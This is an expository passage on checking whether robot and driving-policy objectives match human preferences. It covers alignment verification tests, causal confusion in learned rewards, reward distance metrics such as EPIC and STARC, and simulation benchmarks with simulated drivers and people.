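Inspection relies on the examiner to think of the right trajectories. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to generate test questions systematically. The aim is a short test, like a driving test, that separates robots whose objectives match a person's from those whose objectives don't. This takes many fewer questions than working out the robot's exact reward function.

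The method assumes the weighted-sum reward. If a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, an acceptable set of weights w must satisfy

w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

This inequality divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. Each further preference adds another inequality, and the robot passes if its weights satisfy all of them. The tester can check the weights directly or have the robot score both trajectories in each pair to see whether the preferred one scores higher.

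The cautious passenger from the merging example, with weights of 0.8 on gap and 0.2 on progress, prefers trajectory A (3, 1) to trajectory B (1, 3). A robot passes this first test only if it puts more weight on gap than on progress, so the hurried robot fails. In a third trajectory, C, the car waits at the end of the slip road until the motorway is empty, scoring (3.2, 0). The passenger prefers A to C, with a reward of 2.6 for A and 2.56 for C. A robot passes this second test only if its weight on progress is more than a fifth of its weight on gap. A robot with weights of 0.9 on gap and 0.1 on progress prefers C and fails for being too cautious. If the weights add up to one, only robots with a gap weight between 0.5 and 0.83 pass both tests.

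The inequality has to be strict. If A only had to score at least as high as B, the check would allow a robot whose reward is zero everywhere. Such a robot never contradicts the passenger, because it scores all trajectories equally, but it could drive in any way.

In one of the small grid worlds that Brown and colleagues tried, a robot has to reach a green square by crossing white squares and avoiding blue water. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the green square to crossing more white squares, and the other checks that it prefers crossing white squares to entering the water.

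Driving is harder because the states are continuous and people can't write down their weights. Brown and colleagues first collected preferences, then used them to estimate the person's weights and removed redundant questions. When a program with known weights supplied the preferences in a driving simulator, the best tests classified robots with 100% accuracy. One of these tests needed only six questions, chosen from 100 preferences. In a pilot with preferences from real people, accuracy was 72%.

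Part of that drop may occur because a cut is permanent, whereas a Bayesian learner lets a later answer cancel an earlier one. Under the choice model with β = 1, the cautious passenger would pick B over A 23% of the time, and that one mistake would make a robot with the passenger's own weights fail. A mistake is even more likely on the question about C, because the rewards for A and C differ by only 0.04 and the passenger would pick C 49% of the time. Brown and colleagues' method can drop questions whose estimated difference in reward is below a chosen tolerance. Without the question about C, the robot with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would pass despite choosing C over A, but that choice would lower the reward by only 0.04 under the passenger's weights.

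Even so, a test that is wrong more than one time in four is not yet reliable enough for deciding whether a car may drive. A single accuracy figure also combines two very different mistakes, because failing a good robot takes some engineering time to sort out, while passing a bad one may put it on the road.

### What the questions take for granted

The proofs assume that the person and the robot judge trajectories by the same features. Suppose the robot's reward contains an extra term that favours passing cyclists at speed. If no test trajectory includes a cyclist, that term is always zero, and the robot answers every question correctly. Brown and colleagues reply that neural networks can learn complicated features, that some robots can detect when a person's input doesn't fit their features and ask for new ones, and that an approximate match can still give a useful test. They take some encouragement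 from the pilot, in which people judged what they saw on a screen instead of a list of features. If about half of the robots were acceptable, the 72% supports the claim that such a test does better than guessing, but not much more.

The method also assumes that the robot is *rational*, meaning that it always takes an action that is best according to its own reward. This assumption lets the tester draw conclusions about situations outside the test. For example, a rational robot that scores merge A above merge B in the test will also choose merges like A on other roads. Real policies often don't take the best action, so the developer still has to test the driving of a car that answers all six questions correctly, because the answers are evidence only about its objective and it may still merge badly.

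If the objective is only implicit, the tester has to judge the robot by its actions. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, because a policy may choose its actions partly at random. Suppose a car yields correctly 99% of the time at a particular junction and pulls out in front of traffic the other 1%. Its chance of a perfect record over 500 trials is below 1%, but no number of trials brings that chance to zero. A tester who could read the probability of every action in every state could check alignment completely in a small finite world, but a real road has far too many states.

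The impossibility result rules out proof, which is a much higher standard than anyone applies to human drivers. Statistical evidence from a robot's actions is still useful, especially when the test situations are well chosen. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing these situations in grid worlds. Asking about every state where a wrong action would have serious consequences produced long tests full of near-duplicates. A method borrowed from teaching, which selects the few trajectories that would best teach the reward to a learner, came close to perfect accuracy with fewer questions.

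They also prove that two environments are enough to check approximate alignment across an infinite family of worlds with the same states and reward, provided the tester can build any environment and see the robot's entire policy in it. No tester of physical robots has those abilities.

### High agreement, bad behaviour

Developers commonly check a learned reward by setting aside some of the human comparisons and testing how many it predicts correctly. A high score on these *held-out* comparisons rules out some faults, such as merely memorising the training data, but it gives very little information about what happens when a policy starts to maximise the reward. Tien, He and colleagues demonstrated this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated arm tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching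 an itch on a person's arm.

Tien and colleagues chose conditions favourable to the learner. A program that knew the true reward labelled 52,326 pairs of trajectories without error, and the learner could observe everything it needed. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
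|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward relied on the signed difference between their positions, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The two measures agree in front of the face, so the learned reward ranked the held-out trajectories almost perfectly. But a policy that minimised the signed difference carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

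Tien and colleagues call this *causal confusion*: the reward depends on something that accompanied good behaviour in the data but didn't make it good. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates it to a well-known example from the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so agents could learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin.

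Tien and colleagues scored both feeding policies with both rewards to find out whether the reward or the training was at fault. The bad policy scored 277 points under the learned reward and −27 under the true reward, while the good policy scored 124 and 129. The training had worked, since it found behaviour that scored very highly under the learned reward, so the fault lay in that reward.

A learned reward can predict nearly every comparison correctly and still be useless. Suppose a car can merge in 1,000 different ways, and the reward ranks 999 of them perfectly but puts the worst one, driving along the hard shoulder, first. In a test on randomly chosen pairs, the reward is wrong only on pairs that include the hard shoulder. These are 0.2% of all pairs, so its accuracy is 99.8%. Yet a policy that maximises this reward will drive along the hard shoulder every time. Its *regret*, the true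 reward it loses compared with the best policy, is as large as it can be.

Random sampling is equally likely to select any merge, but optimisation selects the merge with the highest score, so an error that inflates a merge's score makes that merge more likely to be selected. A larger random test set would measure the 99.8% more precisely without changing the result.

Several ordinary features of human data make the problem worse. Tien and colleagues simulated people who were inconsistent, overweighted the end of a trajectory, skipped pairs in which both options were bad, or picked the wrong option 10% of the time. Policies trained on the resulting rewards did much worse than those trained with perfect labels. The reward models' held-out accuracy stayed high, and for the inconsistent people and those who skipped pairs it was at least as high as with perfect labels. Some reward models with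 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than others that had 98.5% accuracy and were trained on less data.

Leaving relevant information out of the reward model's input also hurt performance. In a separate feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when its reward model received information about the food and 4% when it did not. In the second case, the robot moved the spoon neatly to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward fed the patient 99% of the time without observing the food, so the task was still possible and only the learned reward needed the information.

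### Looking inside a neural reward

The learned rewards in these experiments were small neural networks. Tien and colleagues inspected them with *saliency maps*, which show how much the reward would change if each input changed slightly. On the reaching task, the trained arm had folded itself up and spun rapidly. The map showed that the reward rose slightly with joint speed. In the training data, fast-moving states happened to be a little better than average. The effect of speed on the reward was tiny at normal speeds, but the arm spun fast enough for it to outweigh reaching the target.

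An examiner could have noticed that slope before training a policy, because joint speed is not part of the true reward for this task. With dozens of inputs and a harder task, the wrong slopes would be much less obvious. A saliency map also describes the reward only near the states where it is calculated. In the feeding task, maps calculated with the spoon in front of the face would have shown the reward rising as the spoon approached the mouth, which is correct there.

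Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching policy but didn't help with feeding, where the main error involved an input that the reward needed. Scratching improved sharply only when Tien and colleagues supplied a feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. More data and larger networks had not been enough for the reward model to learn this feature from contact positions and forces. Penalizing the policy for straying from the training data failed because the policy exploited the penalty too.

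Another remedy is to ask people about the behaviour that the current reward produces, retrain, and repeat. One comparison between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head would contradict the signed-difference reward. Tien and colleagues explored this remedy only in a preliminary way. Their main results all come from a single batch of comparisons collected in advance, so preference learning may still work when developers keep asking questions. However, the results show that a developer can't tell from held-out accuracy when to stop.

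### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A common alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward and observe its behaviour, but good behaviour can also hide a bad objective. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument with three outcomes. Suppose a person most wants a robot to hand them a cup, would accept it being put on the table, and least wants it dropped. The robot has learned to rank handing over the cup first, but it ranks dropping the cup above putting it on the table. In every test the person has a free hand, so the robot hands over the cup and the tests don't reveal the error. When the person's hands are later full, the robot drops the cup instead of putting it on the table.

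Comparing the reward functions directly would reveal the wrong order, but simply subtracting one from the other doesn't work. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the numbers a lot without changing any decision. Potential shaping, like the points for getting closer to an exit, can also change every number while leaving the best policies the same. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores both kinds of difference.

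EPIC first removes the shaping. For a reward R on a move from state s to state s′ by action a, it calculates

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Shaping adds to the reward for entering a state and subtracts from the reward for leaving it. The bracketed terms contain the same amounts with opposite signs, so they cancel the shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones, and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

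In a simulated maze, this distance predicted how well policies trained on the learned rewards would do. A reward learned from preferences was at most 0.1 from the true one, and its policy did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations were between 0.4 and 0.93 away, and their policies did badly. The ranking also held in a second maze with the wall moved, which a test of the original policy could not have predicted.

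Gleave and colleagues then built a reward, Mirage, to make their own method fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Its distance from the true reward is 0.00005 when measured on the moves of an expert, who never goes near the spot. The distance is 0.017 on random moves, which would make Mirage look better than the reward learned from preferences. Yet policies trained on Mirage did as badly as any in the experiment. Only a mixture of expert and random moves reached the spot often enough to give a distance of 0.4.

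Mirage is another example of the hard-shoulder problem, which affects every method that judges a reward by sampling it. Tien and colleagues found the same dependence on which states are sampled, without trying to make the method fail. When they measured EPIC on the training states, rewards learned from noisy labels looked closer to the true reward than rewards learned from clean labels. On the states that the trained policies visited, the rewards learned from clean labels looked closer.

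EPIC guarantees an upper limit on regret that shrinks with the distance. But the limit also contains a factor, K, that measures how well the sampled moves cover those the policies will make. K is never less than 1, and if moves are sampled evenly in a finite world, it can be as high as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a grid of nine squares and four actions, that is 324. The distance would then have to be very small for the limit to be useful.

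### Better distances, and a missing reference

Later work has tried to fix EPIC. Because EPIC draws states independently, it scores moves that can't happen, such as a car jumping from one street to another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward gives such moves inaccurate values because it was never trained on them. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses a model of how the world changes to select more plausible moves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem that a tester may have sampled only a few of the possible moves.

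Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), including EPIC co-author Gleave, make a more basic criticism in *STARC*. They argue that regret matters only relative to the difference between the best and worst policies. EPIC's guarantee is instead relative to the size of the numbers in the reward, which can be large even when policies differ very little. They prove that a small EPIC distance guarantees nothing about regret measured their way. Their STARC distances give both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret, so high regret is possible when the distance is large but not when it is small.

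The methods were compared on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance and 0.87 for a slightly different version. This is a modest improvement, measured only in these small worlds.

In a continuous simulated arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated how far several rewards were from the true one. The estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90, when it should have been zero. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for an exactly opposite one. The order is correct, which is enough for choosing the best of several candidates. But sampling error inflates the absolute values far too much to support a rule such as "reject any reward more than 0.5 from the truth".

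Outside benchmarks, developers also rarely have a true reward to measure from. A developer who knew the correct reward for driving in Dallas would use it. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest cluster, because several methods produced similar results. This agreement is weak evidence when the methods share their data. Several rewards trained on spoons that always approach from the front could easily have the same flaw. Comparing a new version of a reward with the one it replaces is more dependable. If the distance is large, the developer can tell that a software update has changed the objective and where the two versions differ most, but not which version is better.

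### Rewards written and judged by AI models

Recent systems have automated part of this checking. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions for a car-racing game from a short text description. Training a top-level agent for the game takes about ten days on one large graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so the system first scores each new reward function by how well it agrees with stored earlier preferences. It then trains agents with only the highest-scoring functions.

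The score, called the trajectory alignment coefficient, is the number of stored preferences that the reward reproduces minus the number it contradicts, divided by the total. A reward that agrees with every preference scores 1, one that contradicts them all scores −1, and random scoring gives about 0. The coefficient quantifies the second sanity check of Knox and colleagues and does not require a trained policy.

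The coefficient is also held-out accuracy on a different scale, so it shares the same weakness. The feeding reward that sent a spoon behind the patient's head predicted 97.6% of the test comparisons and would have had a coefficient of 0.95. The filter in the racing system has a better chance of catching a bad reward because its comparisons include behaviour that earlier rewards produced. After each round of training, the system compares the new agents with one another and adds the results to the store. If one reward produces a car that cuts corners, the next round's candidates are checked against comparisons that include corner-cutting. A new reward can still fail in a new way, and the filter does nothing in the first round because the store is empty.

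The stored preferences come from a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text together, rather than from people. The model compares video and driving data from two agents and picks the better one. Ma and colleagues hypothesise that such models can tell good behaviour from bad as well as humans can. If the model consistently misses a fault, such as squeezing a rival towards the wall, the stored preferences will contain that error and the filter will favour rewards that share it. One team member also reviewed the best agent in each round and gave written feedback, so a person could still catch a fault that was visible in that agent.

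Ma and colleagues tested one car on one track in a racing game with no pedestrians. A developer who wanted to use the method for a delivery robot would first have to measure how often the model disagrees with a varied group of people, particularly about close passes and near misses. Those cases are rare in ordinary footage, so overall agreement could be high even if the model got most of them wrong.

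## Testing in simulation with simulated people

After inspecting the objective, developers run the policy in a simulator, where a bad merge hurts nobody and they can repeat the same scene thousands of times. If the objective is only implicit, simulation is usually the first serious check.

The tester chooses scenarios, such as merges in heavy traffic, and either builds each scene from a recording or generates a new one. The tester also decides how the *simulated people* will behave. These are models of pedestrians, drivers or co-workers that move and may react. The tester then runs the policy and scores it on safety and efficiency.

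The choice of scenarios alone can determine which policy scores higher. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested driving policies on 1,000 random scenes and 1,000 busy ones from a large collection of recorded traffic. They picked the busy scenes with a formula that counts, among other things, how many vehicles crossed the car's path and how often the time to collision fell below 3 s. A drive scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its goal. On the random scenes, a rule-based planner called PDM, which can't change lanes, scored 63.7 out of 100, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 58.8. On the busy scenes, PDM scored 24.0 and the trained policy scored 46.7.

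Randomly chosen scenes represent ordinary driving more accurately, but most ordinary driving is easy. On Val14, a widely used set of test scenes, the planner PDM scores 92 out of 100 by following its lane and checking for collisions, so a high score there is weak evidence that a car can negotiate with other drivers. Even a set with heavy traffic contains few scenes that could lead to a serious crash, and testers have to search for those separately.

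### What the simulator has to reproduce

The machine's own motion is usually the easiest part to simulate. Many driving simulators use a *kinematic bicycle model*, which treats the car as one front wheel and one rear wheel and calculates its path from the steering angle and speed. Distelzweig and colleagues' simulator updates this model every 0.1 s. The model leaves out tyre slip, so an emergency swerve on a simulated wet road will go better than on a real one.

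For a robot arm, testers use a *physics engine*, which calculates the forces on each object over many tiny time steps. An arm's movement through empty air is fairly predictable, but contact is harder to predict because it depends on the objects' friction and softness, which nobody knows exactly for every cup and hand. A simulated handover can therefore succeed with a grip that would drop a real cup.

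Some simulators don't simulate sensors and instead give the policy the exact positions of surrounding objects. This isolates the policy's decisions, but it can't reproduce a crash caused by the cameras missing a pedestrian. A policy that works directly from camera images needs simulated images, which testers can make in several ways. A graphics engine draws the street as a video game would. Scene reconstruction turns recorded footage into a three-dimensional model that can be viewed from new angles. Learned video models generate images from a map and the positions of the vehicles.

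According to *SIMSCALE*, a paper on training cars in reconstructed scenes, graphics engines have a significant *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between a system's behavior in simulation and in the same situation in the real world. Reconstructed streets look much more like the originals, but only near the path of the car that filmed them, because the software has to estimate surfaces that no camera recorded. *SIMSCALE*'s method shifts its cars by no more than 2 m sideways and 20 m along the road. Video models can produce streets that nobody has filmed, but they may invent or lose details from one frame to the next.

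In all eight comparisons in *SIMSCALE*, planners trained on the sharper reconstructions scored higher, but only by 0.1 to 1.6 points.

### Following one merge in open and closed loop

An *open-loop test* compares the robot's proposed actions with a recording, and those actions don't affect what happens next. In a *closed-loop test*, the robot's actions change the scene it meets next, so a merge that looks excellent in an open-loop test can end in a crash in a closed-loop one.

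Suppose a recording shows a human driver accelerating along a slip road at 1 m/s², from 20 to 28 m/s in eight seconds. The driver joins the motorway 10 m ahead of a lorry also travelling at 28 m/s. The policy under test accelerates a little too gently, at 0.8 m/s².

In the open-loop test, the tester resets the car to the human's recorded position and speed every second, then compares the policy's plan for the next second with what the human did. Each of the eight plans falls short by 10 cm, which looks like very good driving.

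In the closed-loop test, the simulator does not move the car back to the human's position. After eight seconds the car is 6.4 m behind that position and 1.6 m/s slower than the human. The gap to the lorry is 3.6 m instead of 10 m, and if the lorry keeps its speed, it will hit the car in just over two seconds.

A real policy's errors change as the situation changes. A good policy accelerates harder when the gap shrinks, and only a closed-loop test can show this recovery. A policy trained by imitation may instead get worse as it moves away from the situations in its demonstrations.

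Open-loop tests also penalise harmless differences. If the policy merges behind the lorry, it ends up tens of metres from the recorded path, but the passenger may not mind. Still, these tests need few resources, use real sensor data and don't require a model of how people react, so they are a sensible way to catch gross errors before running other tests.

### Preference-trained cars on two benchmarks

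NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark, is a partial compromise. As Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *DriveDPO*, it gives the policy real camera and laser-scanner data from a recorded moment and asks for a single four-second plan. The simulator then moves the car along that plan while everyone else follows the recording. Researchers often class NAVSIM as open-loop because the policy cannot react to the results of its plan. In the merge above, if the plan started four seconds before the join, the gap would shrink by only 1.6 m to 8.4 m, and the time to collision would be over 10 s.

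NAVSIM scores the plan by rules instead of by its distance from the human's path:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying in the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. A plan that scores zero on NC or DAC scores zero overall. Otherwise, progress and time to collision count equally.

DriveDPO trains a policy for the NAVSIM benchmark with direct preference optimisation. The policy first learns from a mixture of human driving and NAVSIM's rule scores. It then proposes 1,024 trajectories for each scene. In each preference pair, the winner is the best of these, and the loser stays close to the human's path but scores badly on the rules. Such pairs are informative because a path half a metre from the human's can resemble human driving but still hit a parked car.

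The preference stage raised the NAVSIM score from 88.8 to 90.0. NC rose from 97.9 to 98.5 and progress from 84.0 to 84.3, so safety improved without reducing efficiency. Human drivers scored 94.8, losing points almost entirely on progress. When Shang and colleagues left human demonstrations out of the first stage and trained on the rules alone, progress rose to 85.9 but NC fell to 95.3.

The preferences in each pair came from NAVSIM's rules combined with similarity to the human path, not from people. NAVSIM's rules were then also used to score the policy, which is close to judging a robot by its own reward. The score of 90.0 does show that the training carried over to new scenes, but Shang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture every risk. An NC of 98.5 also implies at-fault collisions in at least 180 or so of the roughly 12,000 test scenes, each only four seconds long.

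Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark that runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with a graphics engine. The car drives 220 short routes and succeeds on a route only if it arrives in time without a traffic violation. The driving score gives partial credit for the share of the route completed and subtracts penalties for violations. DriveDPO scored 62.0 and succeeded on 30.6% of routes. An older method, TCP, succeeded on 30.0%, or one or two fewer routes.

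The drop from 90 to 31 is partly due to the stricter pass mark. The two figures also come from different policies, because Shang and colleagues trained a separate version for Bench2Drive. Even so, they show that a NAVSIM score near the human level is weak evidence that a policy can complete a whole drive.

NAVSIM's score also omits some basic requirements. *DriveReward* (2026) gives the example of a car that should bear right onto a side road but carries straight on, and still scores well if it hits nothing. It adds that the score doesn't cover red lights or solid lines either. Chen, Li and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to grade whether a plan follows the navigation command and whether it is legal. They then trained three driving policies on NAVSIM's rule score alone, and again with these two grades added.

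| Policy | NC | Time to collision | Progress | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 96.9 → 97.4 | 91.5 → 92.4 | 80.3 → 79.5 | 83.3 → 83.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97.9 → 98.1 | 93.6 → 94.1 | 84.7 → 84.5 | 87.9 → 88.4 |
| AdaThinkDrive-8B | 98.2 → 98.6 | 93.8 → 95.4 | 85.1 → 84.5 | 89.3 → 89.9 |

All three policies became slightly safer and slightly slower. For the smallest policy, the gain and the loss cancelled out in the overall score. That result depends on NAVSIM weighting progress and time to collision equally, and a developer who cared more about safety would call the change an improvement.

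On Bench2Drive, the result for efficiency was the other way round.

| Training | Driving score | Success | Efficiency | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 122.1 | 42.9 |
| Plus NAVSIM's rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 124.4 | 14.8 |
| Plus the two new grades | 57.1 | 27.2% | 128.3 | 11.4 |

The policy became more successful and more efficient, but comfort fell by almost three-quarters. The driving score still rose because Bench2Drive reports comfort separately. NAVSIM probably would not have revealed this drop, because nearly every policy scores between 99 and 100 on its comfort measure. Bench2Drive also has limitations, since its images come from a graphics engine and programs control the other vehicles.

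People again did none of the grading. A general-purpose vision-language model supplied the legality labels, so the reward model's 97.6% accuracy on legality is its rate of agreement with those labels. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, a project with several Waymo co-authors, also used such a model to choose the preferred trajectories for training, but they tested the result against ratings from people. The average rating was 11.94% higher than the original model's. Human ratings are a much more independent measure, but the test was open-loop, so it measures whether people approve of the plan and not what happens when the car carries it out.

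The choice of scenes also affects the results. *SIMSCALE* reports that a planner called DiffusionDrive scored 84.2 on NAVSIM's ordinary test and 27.5 on a harder one, navhard. Part of the drop comes from how navhard is scored, because it has two stages and its total is close to the product of the two stage scores. Those scores, 66.7% and 40.5%, are still both well below 84.2.

### Drivers who replay, follow rules or imitate

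The simplest simulated driver replays a recording. Its movements are realistic for the original scene, but it can't react when the tested car does something different from the car in the recording.

Suppose the policy pulls out 12 m ahead of a van travelling at 10 m/s, then settles at 8 m/s behind a bus. A real van driver would ease off. Slowing at 1 m/s² for two seconds would be routine and would shrink the gap from 12 m to 10 m. The replayed van continues at 10 m/s because no car pulled out in the recording, and it hits the car six seconds later. A tester who counts this collision against the policy will reject an acceptable merge.

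Replay can also make a test too easy. If the recorded drivers slowed down to let the original driver in, they will slow down for the policy too, even if its driving would not have led real drivers to do so. Some simulators mix replay with reactive models. In the one Distelzweig and colleagues used, simulated drivers can react, but pedestrians and cyclists always follow their recordings.

Rule-based drivers react to other vehicles. The most common is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which calculates acceleration from the driver's speed v, the desired speed v₀ and the gap s to the vehicle ahead.

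acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here, a is the maximum acceleration, δ controls how gradually the driver approaches the desired speed, and s* is the gap the driver wants. Suppose a is 1 m/s², the driver is at the desired speed, and a car merges in front, leaving half the desired gap. The speed term is 1 and the gap term is 4, so the driver brakes at 4 m/s².

This driver always brakes immediately and is never distracted, so a policy that forces its way in will avoid a collision far more often than on a real motorway. The formula also accounts only for the vehicle ahead in the same lane, so the driver never slows to let someone in from a slip road, which puts a policy that waits for an opening at a disadvantage. A test in this kind of traffic can therefore favour the pushier of two policies because of how the simulated drivers behave rather than how real drivers would.

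*Learned* drivers are models trained on recorded traffic. SMART, for example, predicts the next half-second of movement for every road user, moves them all, and predicts again. This captures much more of the variety in human driving than a single formula can. But these models are themselves policies trained by imitation, and their errors accumulate as the simulation runs. When Distelzweig and colleagues used SMART to drive the tested car, SMART left the road more often than any of the other planners. A simulated driver with the same weakness may swerve into the tested car for no reason, so the tester has to watch the run to see which car was at fault. Ordinary recordings also contain few examples of people reacting to very bad driving, so the model learns little about how to respond when the tested policy drives that way.

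Testers can also vary how cautious the simulated drivers are. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one network that takes reward weights as input, then changed the weights to get aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. The aggressive drivers crashed most. The cautious drivers crashed slightly more often than the normal ones, which the researchers attribute to hesitation causing conflicts in dense traffic. PDM, the planner that can't change lanes, did worst among the cautious drivers because they stopped to yield and blocked its way.

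### Scoring the realism of simulated drivers

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is the main public comparison of simulated road users. According to *ECoSim* (2026), each entry must simulate up to 128 road users for eight seconds, 32 times from the same starting point. The evaluator puts the 32 values of a feature, such as a driver's speed after three seconds, in a histogram and reads off the probability of the real driver's value. If the real driver was going 9 m/s and 16 of the 32 runs fall in the same speed band, the probability is 0.5. If only one run does, it is about 0.03.

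The features cover how road users move, how they interact and how well they keep to the road. A weighted average gives one score between 0 and 1. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that collisions and road departures typically count double. The organisers change the details each year, and the 2025 version added a check for red-light violations, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025).

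That paper's model, SMART-R1, scored 0.7855 under the 2025 rules, and another learned model, VBD, scored 0.7200. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists both scores and 0.7145 for its own model, which gives up some realism so that testers can control how the simulated drivers behave. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 under the 2024 rules for SUMO, a long-established rule-based traffic simulator.

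These numbers are closer to the maximum than they look. Distelzweig and colleagues applied the 2024 rules to their own scenes and found that even the recorded traffic scored only 0.80. SMART scored 0.74, IDM 0.67 and random movement 0.41. Scores from different years aren't strictly comparable, but a good learned model clearly scores much closer to recorded traffic than to random movement.

A high realism score does not show that simulated drivers are nearly good enough for safety tests. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had the best realism score, 0.755, yet it crashed more than a rival that scored 0.725. If simulated drivers crash too often on their own, the tested car will be involved in collisions that real traffic would not have produced. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in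 Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) reports that the official evaluator scores only selected road users, favouring those with long enough recordings, so strange behaviour by the others does not lower the score.

A more basic limitation is that the challenge compares simulated traffic with recordings in which nobody encountered the policy under test. A model can reproduce ordinary speeds and gaps very well and still simulate the wrong response when an automated car cuts in at half the usual distance, which is the response a merging test depends on.

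### Simulated people indoors

Simulations for household robots need people with bodies. *Habitat 3.0* (2023) presents an indoor simulator with humanoids that vary in appearance and movement. It studies robots that find and follow a person, and robots that share the work of rearranging objects in a home. The robots learned to follow people safely and to split the work so that it finished sooner, without being explicitly programmed to do either.

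In Habitat 3.0, a real person can also control the humanoid with a mouse and keyboard or a virtual-reality headset. This is a useful intermediate test because a person makes the humanoid's decisions and the robot can't injure anyone. But someone steering a humanoid from a desk has no reason to flinch when the robot comes close, and can't feel through a keyboard how hard the robot pushed a cup into the humanoid's hand.

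*Robots Ask the Way* (2026) extends the simulator to scenes with several people and calls the result Habitat 3.0c. The simulated people follow a standard rule for avoiding collisions, in which each walker does part of the dodging. If everyone always dodged, a robot could learn to push through crowds without colliding with anyone. To prevent this, the simulator includes a 25% chance that people ignore the robot for a whole episode and may walk straight into it, so the robot has to learn to give way.

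The 25% share of inattentive people is a design choice, not a measurement of how often people fail to notice robots, so a collision rate from this simulator can't be applied to a real corridor. A tester could learn more by varying the share. If collisions rise steeply when it goes from 25% to 35%, the robot relies heavily on people to get out of its way.

### Robots that practise with copies of themselves

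Developers often train a policy by *self-play*, in which copies of the policy control everyone in the scene. Self-play needs no human data and has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that cooperation differs from competition because a partner's unexpected mistake hurts both partners, while an opponent's usually helps the agent.

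They tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it on a plate for 20 points. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchen layouts, about 16 games for each. They split the recordings in half and trained a simple imitation model of a human player on each half. An agent trained with one model as its partner, and the other model stood in for a person in the tests.

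Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the simulated person, with whom agents trained with the human model did considerably better. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, so an agent would wait there for soup while its partner filled the other pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they had usually learned to coordinate by all moving in one direction, and they kept colliding with partners who went the other way.

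The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people learned their partner's habits and worked around them, which the human model couldn't do. A simulated person who never adapts can therefore make a robot's odd habits seem more harmful than they would be with real people. This offers little reassurance about delivery robots, though, because a pedestrian who meets one for the first time has had no chance to learn its habits.

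The human model was crude. It sometimes got stuck repeating an action, so the researchers made it move at random after three steps in the same place. They also considered whether the benefit came from the model's randomness, which exposes the agent to more situations, rather than its resemblance to people. They thought this was unlikely because agents trained with a population of different partners had the same trouble as the self-play agents. But they acknowledged that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

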